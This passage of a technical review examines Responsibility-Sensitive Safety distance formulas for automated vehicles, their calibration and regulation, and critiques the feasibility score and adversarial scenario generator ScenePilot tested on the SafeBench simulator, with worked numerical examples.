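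They replaced the formula's maximum acceleration with the follower's acceleration at the previous time step, if it was positive, and added a fixed gap for when the cars are standing still. They then built the original and modified distances into two controllers. One was the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how drivers adjust their speed to the car in front. The other was model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the first part of each plan.

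With the modified distance, both controllers drove faster on average, left smaller gaps and accelerated more comfortably. RSS also made at least 80 per cent of the human drivers' near-crashes less severe. For the majority of near-crashes, the average shortest time to collision rose from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with model predictive control and from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds with the intelligent driver model. An earlier version, *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (Hassanin, Wang and Wu, 2021), compared only the modified controllers with the human drivers and reported that 88 per cent of events were less severe.

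This is good evidence that a car using RSS would handle most of these situations better than the people who were driving. It is weaker evidence for the particular formula, because a follower that keeps a longer gap will usually have a longer time to collision, whatever rule it uses to choose the gap. The improvement also does not come from the shorter distance alone, because that distance caused problems with the stability of the acceleration and Hassanin and colleagues had to modify both controllers.

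The modified distance also loses part of the guarantee. With Intel's values, a car at a steady 25 m/s would need 64.1 metres plus the standstill gap, instead of 89.2 metres. But the car's acceleration at the previous time step does not limit its next acceleration, so the gap may be too short if the car then speeds up. The RSS+ variant at least requires the car to hold the acceleration it chose.

Other researchers have used recorded driving to choose the parameter values. To calibrate and evaluate RSS, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) recreated in a simulator 200 cut-ins from the Shanghai recordings in which the time to collision fell below 3 seconds. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) used recordings from Los Angeles and treated calibration as an optimisation problem. Its method checks the parameters against both safe and dangerous driving, so it does not need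 many recorded crashes.

*SafeCast* (2025) uses RSS to improve predictions of where other vehicles will go. It estimates acceleration and braking limits from recorded driving, both to make the model less cautious and to account for differences in weather, road surface, vehicles and driving style. For highways, it sets a response time of 0.8 seconds and a lateral tolerance of 1 metre, ten times Intel's suggested value.

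Such values cannot simply be copied one at a time. With Intel's other lateral values, a tolerance of 1 metre would give a safe lateral distance of 1.63 metres between two cars keeping straight. Two cars 2 metres wide, centred in neighbouring 3.5-metre lanes, are only 1.5 metres apart, so ordinary driving side by side would count as laterally unsafe.

A more basic difficulty with calibration is that recordings show how people usually drive, while the proof needs limits that nobody exceeds. If hardly any leader in the data brakes harder than 5 m/s², the fitted limit may be close to 5 m/s², and the guarantee then doesn't cover a leader that brakes at 8 m/s² in an emergency. Fitting the values to dangerous encounters captures more extreme behaviour, but it can also make the gaps people left in those encounters look acceptable. Calibration can show whether a setting would fit into real traffic,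 but it cannot supply the worst-case limits that the proof needs.

### Braking before it is urgent

RSS has also been criticized for responding too late. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) compared it with two driver models from UN Regulation 157, on automated driving systems, and with the Fuzzy Safety Model, which came from the same researchers. The models are meant to distinguish crashes that an automated car should prevent from crashes that nobody could prevent. The two UN models have an all-or-nothing response, as RSS does, whereas the fuzzy model starts with comfortable braking as the risk rises.

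Anticipation greatly reduced the number of situations that counted as unpreventable. Of the four models checked against real traffic, the fuzzy model proved the most suitable and was included in the proposal to amend the regulation. These results don't contradict the complaint that RSS is too cautious, because RSS can require a very long gap but no action from the driver until the gap is too short.

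Mobileye had proposed a gentler response several years earlier in *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018). The paper proposes using RSS in cars with human drivers, where sudden hard braking by the car could itself be dangerous. It compares this proposal with automatic emergency braking, which typically acts when the time to collision falls to one or two seconds and so does not react to a car following too closely at almost the same speed.

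Their system would start braking gradually as soon as the RSS distance became unsafe. They generalise the definition of safe distance to allow any braking profile, meaning any rule for how a car slows from its current speed to zero. A distance is safe if the two cars can follow their profiles to a stop without colliding. The follower must then never be faster than its profile allows, and the leader must never be slower than its own.

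In the smooth profile, the braking rate rises steadily by j metres per second squared every second until it reaches the minimum rate b₁, and then stays there. This limits the jerk. For a car that starts at a steady speed v₁ and is fast enough to reach full braking before it stops, the rise takes T = b₁/j seconds. The safe distance behind a leader that brakes at b₂ is then:

d = v₁T − jT³/6 + (v₁ − ½jT²)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

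Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s, with rates of 4 and 8 m/s² as before, and the braking rises by 2 m/s² every second. The follower covers 47.3 metres in the first two seconds and slows to 21 m/s. It needs another 55.1 metres to stop, and subtracting the leader's 39.1 metres leaves a safe distance of 63.4 metres. If the braking rises half as fast, the distance is 86.4 metres. With full braking at 4 m/s² from the start, it would be 39.1 metres. (The stopping times printed in the paper leave out the T seconds before full braking, but the distances are unaffected.)

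The profile makes braking more comfortable but requires a longer gap. It also sets the response time to zero, because the system is supposed to start braking as soon as the distance becomes unsafe. If the car instead takes half a second to react and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, the required gap grows from 63.4 to 87.4 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues see a practical advantage in gentle braking. Carmakers tune emergency braking to avoid false alarms, because a sudden stop for a car that isn't there may cause a rear-end crash, but this tuning makes the system miss some real dangers. A false alarm matters less if the car only slows gently, so a preventive system can react to more situations and operate at high speed. Mobileye likens such a system to electronic stability control, which works in the background to keep a car from skidding.

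They estimate that the system could eliminate about 99 per cent of front-to-rear crashes. A US insurance industry institute found that cars with forward collision warning and emergency braking had 64 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. The two figures are not comparable, because the 64 per cent comes from crash records, while the 99 per cent depends on the system failing in no more than one dangerous situation in a hundred and on the rest ending safely.

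*Vision Zero* only partly answers the criticism that RSS is too cautious. On throughput, it argues that lowering a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h makes every journey take about two-thirds longer, whereas RSS slows a car only when its driver has been careless. This is a fair point about speed, but it does not address how many cars fit in a lane. That number depends on the gaps between cars, which the smooth profile can lengthen.

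### Who should set the values

Mobileye also replies more generally that the values are adjustable and should be agreed with regulators, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed from the start. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) compares the choice to setting speed limits. One country might require larger gaps for safety, while another might prefer self-driving cars to blend into its traffic. *Vision Zero* adds that maps built from data collected by many cars could show regulators how people drive on each road. Intel's *How designing an AV safety model enabled better safety solutions* (2019) suggests that the rules may eventually become a binding contract between road users, with "huge upside potential for traffic flow".

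The comparison with speed limits works well for the follower's acceleration, because a car can be built to obey a limit on it. Intel suggests allowing a car to accelerate only up to the speed limit. Intel's suggested parameter values give a safe distance of 41.4 metres at 50 km/h. If the speed limit is also 50 km/h, the restriction would reduce this distance to 25.9 metres, close to the 25 metres that German drivers customarily leave.

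Regulation works less well for the leader's braking. Intel questions whether a legal limit below what brakes can physically do would be possible or tolerable, since drivers may need all their braking in an emergency. Koopman and colleagues add that too strict a limit would cause more crashes of other kinds, such as single-car crashes. A regulator can decide how much caution to require on icy roads, but somebody still has to measure the friction or assume the lowest plausible value.

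Regulators already set distances of this kind outside RSS. UN Regulation 171 covers driver-assistance systems that can change lanes while a human driver remains responsible. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (Mattas, Vass and colleagues, 2025) describes the regulation's minimum distance to a vehicle approaching from behind in the target lane. The regulation assumes that the approaching driver reacts after 1.4 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s² until the speeds match, and it requires one second of travel to remain between the vehicles.

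If the car changing lanes is travelling at 25 m/s and the car behind at 30 m/s, the UN formula requires a distance of 36.2 metres. RSS with Intel's values for a human driver would require 199 metres, mainly because the UN formula assumes the car changing lanes keeps its speed, while RSS allows for it braking to a stop. If that car braked at 8 m/s² as soon as it had moved over, 36.2 metres would be too short even if the car behind reacted in 1.4 seconds and braked equally hard.

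In autumn 2024, Mattas and colleagues also drove six commercially available vehicles with advanced driver assistance in ordinary traffic on a motorway near Nashville, and recorded 692 lane changes. In 161 of them, another test vehicle was less than 100 metres behind in the target lane. They had enough data to study the safety margins of three vehicles' systems. None was designed to meet the UN requirements, which do not apply in the United States, and all three made lane changes that forced the vehicle behind to slow down. Using their model of an attentive driver, the researchers rated one lane change a hard challenge for the driver behind because it left so little room.

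A regulator that adopted Intel's values would therefore require more than five times the UN distance in this example, and some cars on the road do not keep even the UN distance. Shorter distances would fit existing traffic better but protect against fewer emergencies. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2024) point out in *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow* that safety rules inevitably affect traffic flow, although regulators have given this effect only marginal attention.

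## How the distance rules become a feasibility score

A gap can be unsafe under RSS even when a crash is still easy to avoid. Suppose two cars are driving at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart, when the leader brakes at 8 m/s². With the half-second response time and the braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s² from the earlier examples, the safe distance is 43.2 metres, more than twice the gap. But if the follower holds its speed for half a second and then also brakes at 8 m/s², it needs a gap of only 10 metres and stops 10 metres behind the leader.

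The extra length makes sense in a rule for how to drive, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a car to be careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Testing whether a crash was avoidable requires a different distance, below which nothing the car could do would prevent the crash.

Ruan and colleagues designed a feasibility score, σ, to find situations that are difficult but "still physically avoidable". It rates a single 0.1-second frame of the simulation. The score is meant to be zero or more if some permitted braking or steering could still prevent a collision, and negative if none could.

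### The physics-limit distances

The score starts from the RSS distances with the reserve taken out. There is no response time and no acceleration, and both vehicles brake at once, as hard as they can. Let v₁ and v₂ be the two speeds, and let b₁ and b₂ now stand for each vehicle's strongest braking. For vehicles driving towards each other, the physics-limit distance is the sum of the two braking distances:

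d = v₁²/(2b₁) + v₂²/(2b₂)

For one vehicle following another, it is the larger of two expressions:

v₁²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)  and  (v₁ − v₂)²/(2(b₁ − b₂))

The first compares the stopping points, and the second checks for a collision midway through braking. The lateral distances use lateral speeds and lateral braking in the same way. They are a sum if the vehicles are moving towards each other and a difference if both are moving to the same side.

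According to Ruan and colleagues, a collision is unavoidable by braking alone once the actual gap is shorter than this distance. For oncoming vehicles this is true. The formula already assumes that the other driver is braking as hard as possible, so if the two braking distances do not fit into the gap, no braking can help. (If the other vehicle does not brake, a longer gap may be hopeless too.)

The claim is too strong for a follower, because hard braking by the leader is the worst case rather than the best. With the values Ruan and colleagues use, two cars at 20 m/s have a physics-limit distance of 16.7 metres. A car following at 15 metres is inside that limit, but it would hit the leader only if the leader braked hard, and a scenario generator may never make the leader do so.

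### From positions to a score

The next step is to measure the clearance between the outlines of the two vehicles. The calculation uses axes fixed to the ego vehicle, with x pointing along it and y across it. Let Dₓ and D_y be the distances between the vehicles' centres on these axes and Δψ the angle between their headings. The clearances are:

cₓ = |Dₓ| − (L₁ + L₂|cos Δψ| + W₂|sin Δψ|)

c_y = |D_y| − (W₁ + W₂|cos Δψ| + L₂|sin Δψ|)

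Here L and W have to be half of each vehicle's length and width, which is how the simulator, CARLA, stores them. If L were the full length, the calculated clearance between two 4.5-metre cars with 10 metres between their bumpers would be only 5.5 metres. A negative clearance means the vehicles overlap on that axis. For example, two cars in the same lane overlap laterally, and two cars side by side overlap longitudinally.

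Dividing each clearance by the speed at which it is shrinking gives a time to collision for each axis, and the calculation uses the shorter of the two, t. Ruan and colleagues assume constant speeds. If they assumed braking, t would be longer, and the next step would overstate how far a vehicle could move aside. They recalculate t in every frame.

A car that cannot stop in time may still be able to move out of the way, so the score includes a credit for this. The axis with the shorter time gets no credit. On the other axis, the credit is the distance that the vehicles could put between themselves before time t:

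l = ½at²

where a is their greatest possible relative acceleration on that axis. The credit applies only if the clearance on that axis is also shrinking.

Each axis then has a shortfall, which is the part of the physics-limit distance that neither the clearance nor the credit covers. It counts as zero if they cover everything:

s = max(0, d − c − l)/d

The score combines the two shortfalls:

σ = 1 − √(sₓ² + s_y²)

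These are the values that Ruan and colleagues use:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's strongest longitudinal braking | 3.0 m/s² |
| Other vehicle's strongest longitudinal braking | 4.0 m/s² |
| Ego vehicle's strongest lateral braking | 2.0 m/s² |
| Other vehicle's strongest lateral braking | 1.5 m/s² |
| Minimum lateral safe distance | 0.30 (presumably metres) |
| Largest angle between headings that counts as the same direction | 30° |
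| Exponent for combining the two shortfalls | 2 |
| Simulator step | 0.1 s |
| Lower bound on time to collision | 0.0001 |
| Cap on large distances | 10,000 |

The list has no value for the relative acceleration. Adding the two lateral rates gives 3.5 m/s².

The 30-degree threshold can change the result abruptly. Suppose the ego vehicle is behind another car, both travelling at 15 m/s, and the other car is turning away. At an angle of 29 degrees, the two count as driving in the same direction, and the safe longitudinal distance is 16 metres. If the threshold switches between the two formulas, then at 31 degrees they count as oncoming and the distance jumps to 58 metres, although the other car is still heading away from the ego vehicle at almost the same speed as before.

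### A right-angle crossing

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a junction at 15 m/s and another car approaches from the side at 10 m/s. The clearance is 15 metres along the ego vehicle's path and 12 metres across it.

Along its path, the ego vehicle needs 15²/(2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to stop. The other car has no speed in that direction, so it adds nothing to this distance. Across the path, only the other car is moving, and it needs 10²/(2 × 1.5) = 33.3 metres to stop. This calculation uses the lateral braking rate of 1.5 m/s² because the other car's forward motion is sideways relative to the ego vehicle.

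The longitudinal clearance would run out in 15/15 = 1 second and the lateral clearance in 12/10 = 1.2 seconds, so t is 1 second and the credit applies to the lateral axis. With a relative acceleration of 3.5 m/s², the credit is 1.75 metres.

| | Longitudinal | Lateral |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-limit distance | 37.5 m | 33.3 m |
| Clearance | 15 m | 12 m |
| Credit | 0 m | 1.75 m |
| Shortfall | 0.60 | 0.59 |

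The score is 1 − √(0.60² + 0.59²), or about 0.16, so the crash counts as avoidable. If both cars keep the same speeds, the score falls below zero about 0.3 seconds later.

The result depends on which braking rate applies to the crossing car. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² along its own path, its distance shortens to 12.5 metres, the lateral shortfall disappears and the score rises to 0.40.

We can also check directly whether the ego vehicle can avoid a collision. Suppose both cars are 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide. If neither reacts, they collide after 1.2 seconds. Braking at 3 m/s² would not stop the ego vehicle in time and would only keep it in the other car's path for longer. It would do better to keep its speed and steer away from the approaching car. But if it accelerates sideways at 2 m/s² and the other car does not slow down, the other car still hits its rear, about 0.04 seconds before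 the ego vehicle would have got clear.

The two cars avoid a collision only if the other car slows at 1.5 m/s², and the 3.5 m/s² of relative acceleration includes that deceleration. An adversarial vehicle cannot be relied on to slow down, so a positive score here does not mean that the ego vehicle could have avoided a collision on its own within the score's limits.

### What a score of zero means

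If neither clearance is negative, neither shortfall can exceed 1, so a shortfall on one axis alone cannot make the score negative. This matches the RSS rule that a situation is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. With both clearances non-negative, the lowest possible score is 1 − √2, or about −0.41.

Ruan and colleagues say that a score of exactly zero lies on the physical boundary between avoidable and unavoidable. Their derivation doesn't ensure this, because the position of zero also depends on how the two shortfalls are combined. They square the shortfalls because this gives an elliptical boundary, a convenient approximation of a vehicle's shape. With the same cars, speeds and brakes, the crossing would have scored −0.19 and counted as unavoidable if they had added the shortfalls, or scored 0.40 if they had used only the larger one.

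The score can be negative even when the cars will not collide. Suppose the other car in the same crossing starts 4 metres further back, with a lateral clearance of 16 metres. If nobody brakes or steers, the ego vehicle is clear of the other car's path after 1.43 seconds and the other car arrives after 1.6 seconds, so they miss. But after 0.6 seconds, when the clearances have shrunk to 6 and 10 metres, the shortfalls are 0.84 and 0.69 and the score is −0.09. By the stated definition, this means that no braking or steering could prevent a collision, yet the cars avoid one if neither driver brakes or steers. If the crossing car's braking rate is 4 m/s², the score turns negative about a quarter of a second later, but still before the ego vehicle has passed.

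This happens because crossing cars usually avoid each other by passing at different times, without either having to be able to stop. The right-of-way checks in RSS can take timing into account, but Ruan and colleagues use only the longitudinal and lateral formulas, and treat right of way as a matter of deciding responsibility afterwards. Their score therefore lacks the part of RSS designed for this case, although their test scenarios include cars that run red lights or turn left across oncoming traffic.

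### One car following another

The printed formula has a more serious problem with ordinary driving in a single lane. Suppose the ego vehicle is 100 metres behind another car and both are travelling at 20 m/s. Both cars are 2 metres wide and exactly in line. The physics-limit distance along the lane is 16.7 metres, so there is no longitudinal shortfall.

The cars overlap laterally by their full width, so the lateral clearance is −2 metres. Neither is moving sideways, so the lateral physics-limit distance would be zero, and the minimum of 0.30 metres presumably replaces it. There is no credit, because the lateral clearance is not shrinking. The lateral shortfall is then (0.30 + 2)/0.30 = 7.67, which gives a score of −6.67, the same as if the other car were a kilometre ahead.

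More generally, the score is negative whenever the vehicles overlap on one axis and the credit does not make up for the overlap. The lateral overlap also means that the score barely reflects the longitudinal gap, which is the one that matters. At 2 metres behind the other car, the score is −6.72, almost the same as at 100 metres.

Ruan and colleagues link to a code repository, but in May 2026 it held only a notice that they were preparing to release the code before the conference. The software presumably handles overlap differently, because otherwise a generator that had to keep the score above zero could never put a vehicle in the ego vehicle's lane. Two simple repairs would be to treat a negative clearance as zero or to leave out the lateral term when the cars are in line.

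| Gap at 20 m/s | Formula as printed | Negative clearance set to zero | Lateral term left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | −6.67 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 m | −6.68 | −0.08 | 0.60 |
| 2 m | −6.72 | −0.33 | 0.12 |

Setting negative clearances to zero makes the score negative exactly when the gap is shorter than 16.7 metres, which is a reasonable warning if the leader may brake. But the score can never rise above zero, so a leader 100 metres ahead gives the same score as one 17 metres ahead. Leaving out the lateral term makes the score rise with the gap, as it should, but the score then stays positive until the bumpers touch, so a crash would count as avoidable even when the car is 2 metres behind a leader that is braking hard.

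This case also leaves out steering. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, a stationary car blocks its lane 30 metres ahead, and the next lane is free. Braking at 3 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 66.7 metres to stop. But it can pass the obstacle by moving 2 metres to the side, which takes 1.4 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s². It covers 28 metres in that time, so it just gets past.

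The printed formula adds nothing to the score for this swerve because the lateral clearance is not shrinking. Ruan and colleagues added that condition deliberately, but it excludes the most obvious use of steering. If the formula counted the sideways distance the ego vehicle could cover in the 1.5 seconds before impact, the score would rise from −6.69 to 0.43.

### A rear car with better brakes

The formula for one car following another has an error of its own. Ruan and colleagues take the larger of two expressions because, they say, either can be the larger one, depending on the speeds and braking rates. Their own comparison of the two shows otherwise. Let η be v₁/v₂, the ratio of the rear car's speed to the front car's, and κ be b₁/b₂, the ratio of their braking rates. They write the first expression (from the stopping points) minus the second (from the moment of equal speeds) as:

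v₂²/(2b₂) × [(η² − κ)(κ − 1) − κ(η − 1)²]/(κ(κ − 1))

They stop there, but multiplying out the square brackets leaves only −(η − κ)². The difference is therefore:

−v₂²/(2b₂) × (η − κ)²/(κ(κ − 1))

This is never positive when the rear car has the better brakes, because κ is then greater than 1. The equal-speed expression is always at least as large, and the two are equal only when η = κ, which means both cars stop at the same moment. Rizaldi and colleagues had proved the same inequality in 2016 by reducing it to the fact that the squared difference between the stopping times cannot be negative.

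Taking the larger expression therefore always selects the equal-speed one, even when it does not apply. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car travels at 5 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The front car stops after 1.25 seconds and the rear car after 3.75, so only the stopping points matter, and the true minimum gap is 56.25 − 3.125 ≈ 53 metres. The equal-speed expression gives 25²/(2 × 4) ≈ 78 metres. With a gap of 60 metres, the rear car could stop in time, but the gap would be below the calculated limit.

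Koopman and colleagues had made the same mistake in their correction to RSS, but there it only makes a car keep more distance than it needs. In a feasibility score, it can make an avoidable crash count as unavoidable.

With the values that Ruan and colleagues use, the error does not arise when the ego vehicle is behind. Its braking rate of 3 m/s² is lower than the other vehicle's 4 m/s², so the equal-speed expression is zero or negative and the formula gives the right minimum. The error can arise when the adversarial vehicle comes from behind. If it is travelling at 20 m/s and the ego vehicle at 5 m/s, the formula gives 112.5 metres, although 45.8 metres is enough.

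When the vehicle behind is slower, the printed formula can give a minimum gap even though none is needed. For a vehicle at 10 m/s behind an ego vehicle at 20 m/s, it gives 50 metres, because squaring the speed difference removes the minus sign. The appendix derives the equal-speed expression only for a rear car that is catching up, so the software may check for that condition before applying the formula.

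Even the correct distance assumes that the ego vehicle brakes as hard as it can, which a driver should not do when another car is about to hit them from behind. The ego vehicle might avoid the crash just by keeping its speed.

### Weak brakes and instant reactions

A braking limit of 3 m/s² is low for a physical limit. It is less than a third of 1 g, and UN Regulation 171 assumes the same rate for a driver who has to slow down for another car's lane change. A student project at Carnegie Mellon University classes braking below 3 m/s² as comfortable. It examined 103,173 scenes of recorded driving used to train a self-driving system, and braking stayed within that range in 75.7 per cent of them. The hardest braking in any scene was 4.84 m/s², but this shows only what drivers needed, and cars can brake much harder on dry roads.

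Leaving out the response time, by contrast, makes crashes look more avoidable than they are, because no driver or computer reacts instantly. The table compares the distance the score allows for stopping with the distance a car needs if it reacts after a delay and then brakes at 8 m/s². The last column gives the stopping distance from the avoidability test by Ghazal and colleagues, which assumes braking of 6.5 m/s² and no delay.

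| Speed | Feasibility score: 3 m/s², no delay | 8 m/s² after 0.5 s | 8 m/s² after 1 s | Ghazal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4.2 m | 4.1 m | 6.6 m | 3.4 m |
| 10 m/s | 16.7 m | 11.3 m | 16.3 m | 9.2 m |
| 15 m/s | 37.5 m | 21.6 m | 29.1 m | 18.8 m |
| 25 m/s | 104.2 m | 51.6 m | 64.1 m | 49.6 m |

Assuming weak brakes usually changes the stopping distance more than assuming no delay. At 15 m/s, stopping at 3 m/s² with no delay takes the same distance as braking at 8 m/s² after a delay of almost 1.6 seconds. At 25 m/s, the equivalent delay is 2.6 seconds. The two assumptions roughly cancel only at low speeds, at about 5 m/s for a half-second delay and just under 10 m/s for a one-second delay.

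For most approaches to an obstacle on a dry road, then, the score underestimates a car's ability to stop. This is the safer error if testers want to be sure that every crash they keep was avoidable. But it also leads them to discard near-crashes in which firm braking could have prevented a collision, the same fault Ruan and colleagues found in ordinary RSS. On ice, the score overestimates the car's ability to stop, because it has no term for friction and a car there cannot brake even at 3 m/s².

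When one car follows another, the physics-limit distance depends on the ratio between their braking rates as well as the size of those rates. At 25 m/s, braking rates of 3 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 4 m/s² for the leader give a distance of 26 metres, slightly more than a one-second gap. If both could brake at 8 m/s², the distance would be zero, so the 26 metres come entirely from the assumption that the ego vehicle has weaker brakes.

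Ruan and colleagues do not explain why they use 3 m/s². If it is the hardest braking that the driving policies in their tests can request, it is a fair limit for those policies. But the boundary would then depend on the controller, and they say their score improves on earlier methods because its boundary is independent of the controller.

A response delay is easy to include. Zeng and colleagues keep the ego vehicle on its original course until a set time after the attack begins. In one of their examples, a car cuts in on a motorway and slows down, and the ego vehicle avoids it by braking at 2.8 m/s² after the delay. Such a scenario includes a worked-out way to avoid the collision, whereas σ is only a comparison of distances.

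The assumed braking rate and reaction delay can each determine whether the ego vehicle stops in time in the right-angle crossing described earlier, where it has 15 metres of clearance at 15 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s², it cannot. Braking at 8 m/s² with no delay, it stops in 14.1 metres, just short of the other car's path, and the score rises from 0.16 to 0.41. Adding a half-second delay increases the stopping distance to 21.6 metres, so the vehicle cannot stop before the crossing even at 8 m/s².

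## Generating avoidable crashes with the score

Whether the ego vehicle avoids a crash in a dangerous situation depends on what its brakes and steering can do and how its driving policy uses them. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s when another car stops across its lane. At the feasibility score's braking rate of 3 m/s², it needs 16.7 metres to stop. If the other car is 60 metres ahead, almost any policy will stop in time, and at 12 metres none can. At 25 metres there are 0.8 seconds to spare, so the ego vehicle stops in time if its policy brakes promptly but crashes if the policy takes a full second to react.

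Ruan and colleagues built ScenePilot to find this middle case, which they call the boundary band. A crash there is informative because a better policy would have avoided it. They contrast their approach with FREA, a generator that learns which situations one particular controller can recover from, because a better controller may recover from situations that this one cannot.

### Training on risk and feasibility

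ScenePilot controls the other road users with a small neural network that learns by trial and error, while the ego vehicle's policy stays fixed. In each 0.1-second frame, the network receives the feasibility score σ, calculated from distances and speeds, and φ, an estimate of how close the ego vehicle is to crashing.

A second network learns to estimate φ from six measurements of the interaction. The estimate is meant to be 1 at a collision and 5 per cent lower for each frame before it. A crash certain to happen in one second should therefore give about 0.60, and one two seconds away about 0.36.

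Collisions are too rare for the network to learn quickly from them alone, so Ruan and colleagues add a term that gives it feedback in every frame. Let c be 1 in a frame with a collision and 0 otherwise, γ the discount of 0.95, and F = κ/d, where d is the distance to the nearest adversarial vehicle. The network's output φ̂ is trained towards:

y = c + γφ̂(next frame) + γF(next frame) − F(this frame)

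Over a whole run the F terms cancel except for the first, so the network should learn φ − F, and adding F back gives φ. This only works if φ − F can be negative, but the network's output and its training targets are both limited to between 0 and 1. With κ = 1, the value they use, and distances in metres, φ therefore cannot fall below 1/d. An adversarial vehicle that passes harmlessly at 2 metres gets a risk of at least 0.5, so the generator receives some of its reward just for driving close.

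The generator has to maximise the total of φ over a run while keeping the total of σ at or above a threshold, ε. Later frames count for slightly less in both totals. ScenePilot checks σ in every frame rather than applying a penalty based on the average σ over many runs, because a few frames with very low σ would barely change that average. If σ is below ε in the current frame or the next, the generator learns only from how its action affected σ, so it learns to back off. Otherwise it learns only from the action's effect on φ and becomes more aggressive.

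Ruan and colleagues call this shielding, although it changes only what the generator learns from a run. It does not block any move during the run, so situations in which a crash can no longer be avoided still occur. Every crash includes one, because nothing can prevent an impact in the last moments before it. A generator that kept a correct feasibility score above zero in every frame could therefore never cause a collision.

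### Moving away from the physical limit

The threshold sets how much room the generator should leave the ego vehicle. At zero, the generator may go up to the calculated limit, and at higher values it has to stay further inside that limit. ScenePilot uses eight thresholds from 0 to 0.35, spaced more closely near zero, and moves to the next one every 100 runs. After the highest, it returns to the lowest and resumes training from the version of the generator it saved for that threshold. With 3,000 runs on each route, it completes the sequence almost four times.

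Ruan and colleagues recorded how often the runs ended in a collision during training, for some of the scenarios:

| Threshold ε | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.376 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.258 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.107 |
| 0.3 to 0.35 | 0.070 |
| 0.35 | 0.000 |

They stop at 0.35 because larger margins produce almost no crashes. They think the rate falls because the driving policy is more likely to be able to handle situations further from the physical limit. But the training method could also explain the fall, because a higher threshold makes the generator start backing off earlier in each approach. It would then cause fewer crashes even if the policy were no better at avoiding them. Testing the policy on a fixed set of situations, scored beforehand, would distinguish between the two explanations.

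### The SafeBench tests

Ruan and colleagues ran their experiments on *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022), a public test platform built on the CARLA simulator. It includes eight types of pre-crash situation selected from NHTSA's work: an obstacle on a straight road, an obstacle during a turn, a lane change, overtaking, a car running a red light, an unprotected left turn, a right turn, and a crossing where drivers must work out who goes first. Each type has ten routes that differ in road layout, number of lanes and signs.

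The main experiments use three driving policies to control the ego vehicle, named SAC, PPO and TD3 after the reinforcement-learning methods used to train them. Ruan and colleagues trained ScenePilot against SAC only, separately on each route. Training took about 15 hours per situation type on two graphics cards. They kept the ten most dangerous runs from each route, 100 per situation type, and replayed them with all three policies.

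The ego vehicle crashed in 89.3 per cent of these replays. Of the seven other generators compared, ChatScene had the next highest crash rate at 83.1 per cent, followed by SCENGE at 82.0 and SCSG at 73.4. Four older methods included in SafeBench ranged from 58 to 68 per cent. SafeBench's overall score combines ten measures of safety, progress and driving style, and lower scores mean harder situations. ScenePilot and ChatScene were almost level on this score, at 0.476 and 0.482.

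*ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024) has no feasibility score. It uses a language model to write a short description of a dangerous situation, such as a car braking suddenly as the ego vehicle approaches. ChatScene splits the description into behaviour, road layout and starting positions, finds a matching piece of simulator code for each in a library, and joins the pieces. It then runs the resulting scenario many times with different speeds and distances, and narrows their ranges towards the values that have caused collisions.

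The comparison between the two is less direct than it seems. Ruan and colleagues list 40 collision rates by situation type for ChatScene and the four older generators. All 40 are identical to those published by Zhang and colleagues, so they probably come from that paper. Both teams used the same driving policies, but they selected their runs from pools of different sizes. For each route, Zhang and colleagues simulated five situations 50 times each and kept two runs of each, or ten out of 250. ScenePilot had 3,000 training runs per route to develop its ten. The sampling budgets therefore appear to differ, although Ruan and colleagues describe them as matched.

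Selection also means that 89.3 per cent is not the chance of a ScenePilot run ending in a crash. The crash rate during training was less than half that, even with the lowest thresholds. Such selection is normal for SafeBench. Xu and colleagues generated 3,140 scenarios for their own benchmark and kept the 2,352 that made at least two of four driving policies crash. Choosing the hardest cases makes sense for a stress test, but the resulting crash rate depends on how thorough the search was as well as on the generator.

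The results for each policy show where ScenePilot's lead comes from:

| Driving policy | ChatScene | ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC (used to train ScenePilot) | 0.825 | 0.946 |
| PPO | 0.811 | 0.885 |
| TD3 | 0.856 | 0.850 |

Without SAC, the lead shrinks from 6.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that selecting runs with one policy may favour failures specific to that policy. They also note that the fixed SafeBench routes limit most of the variety to a short period around the conflict.

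*Any2Critical* (2026), which builds scenarios from everyday traffic situations, reports an average collision rate of 89.69 per cent, close to ScenePilot's. The two experiments used different set-ups, so these figures can't show which generator is better.

### Policies with very little information

The three policies receive only four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, the car's forward speed, how fast it is turning, and an indicator of whether a vehicle is in front. None of these describes a car approaching from the side. When another driver runs a red light, the indicator may not change until that driver's car is already in the way.

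The car may be physically able to avoid such a crash even though no policy with those four inputs could. The difference between the physical limit and the policy's limit then comes partly from missing information, which engineers could have predicted from the list of inputs. Xu and colleagues also provide versions with a camera image or a view from above, but Ruan and colleagues kept to the four numbers so they could compare their results with earlier ones.

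They did test more capable systems on one situation type, unprotected left turns. They generated 100 of these against CARLA's built-in Autopilot, then replayed them and situations from an older generator named KING with seven driving systems.

| Driving system | Type | KING | ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | CARLA's traffic controller | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| AIM-BEV | Learned, with data direct from the simulator | 0.00 | 0.15 |
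| TransFuser | Learned, with raw sensor data | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| BehaviorAgent | Rule-based | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| TD3 | Four numbers | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| SAC | Four numbers | 0.60 | 0.79 |
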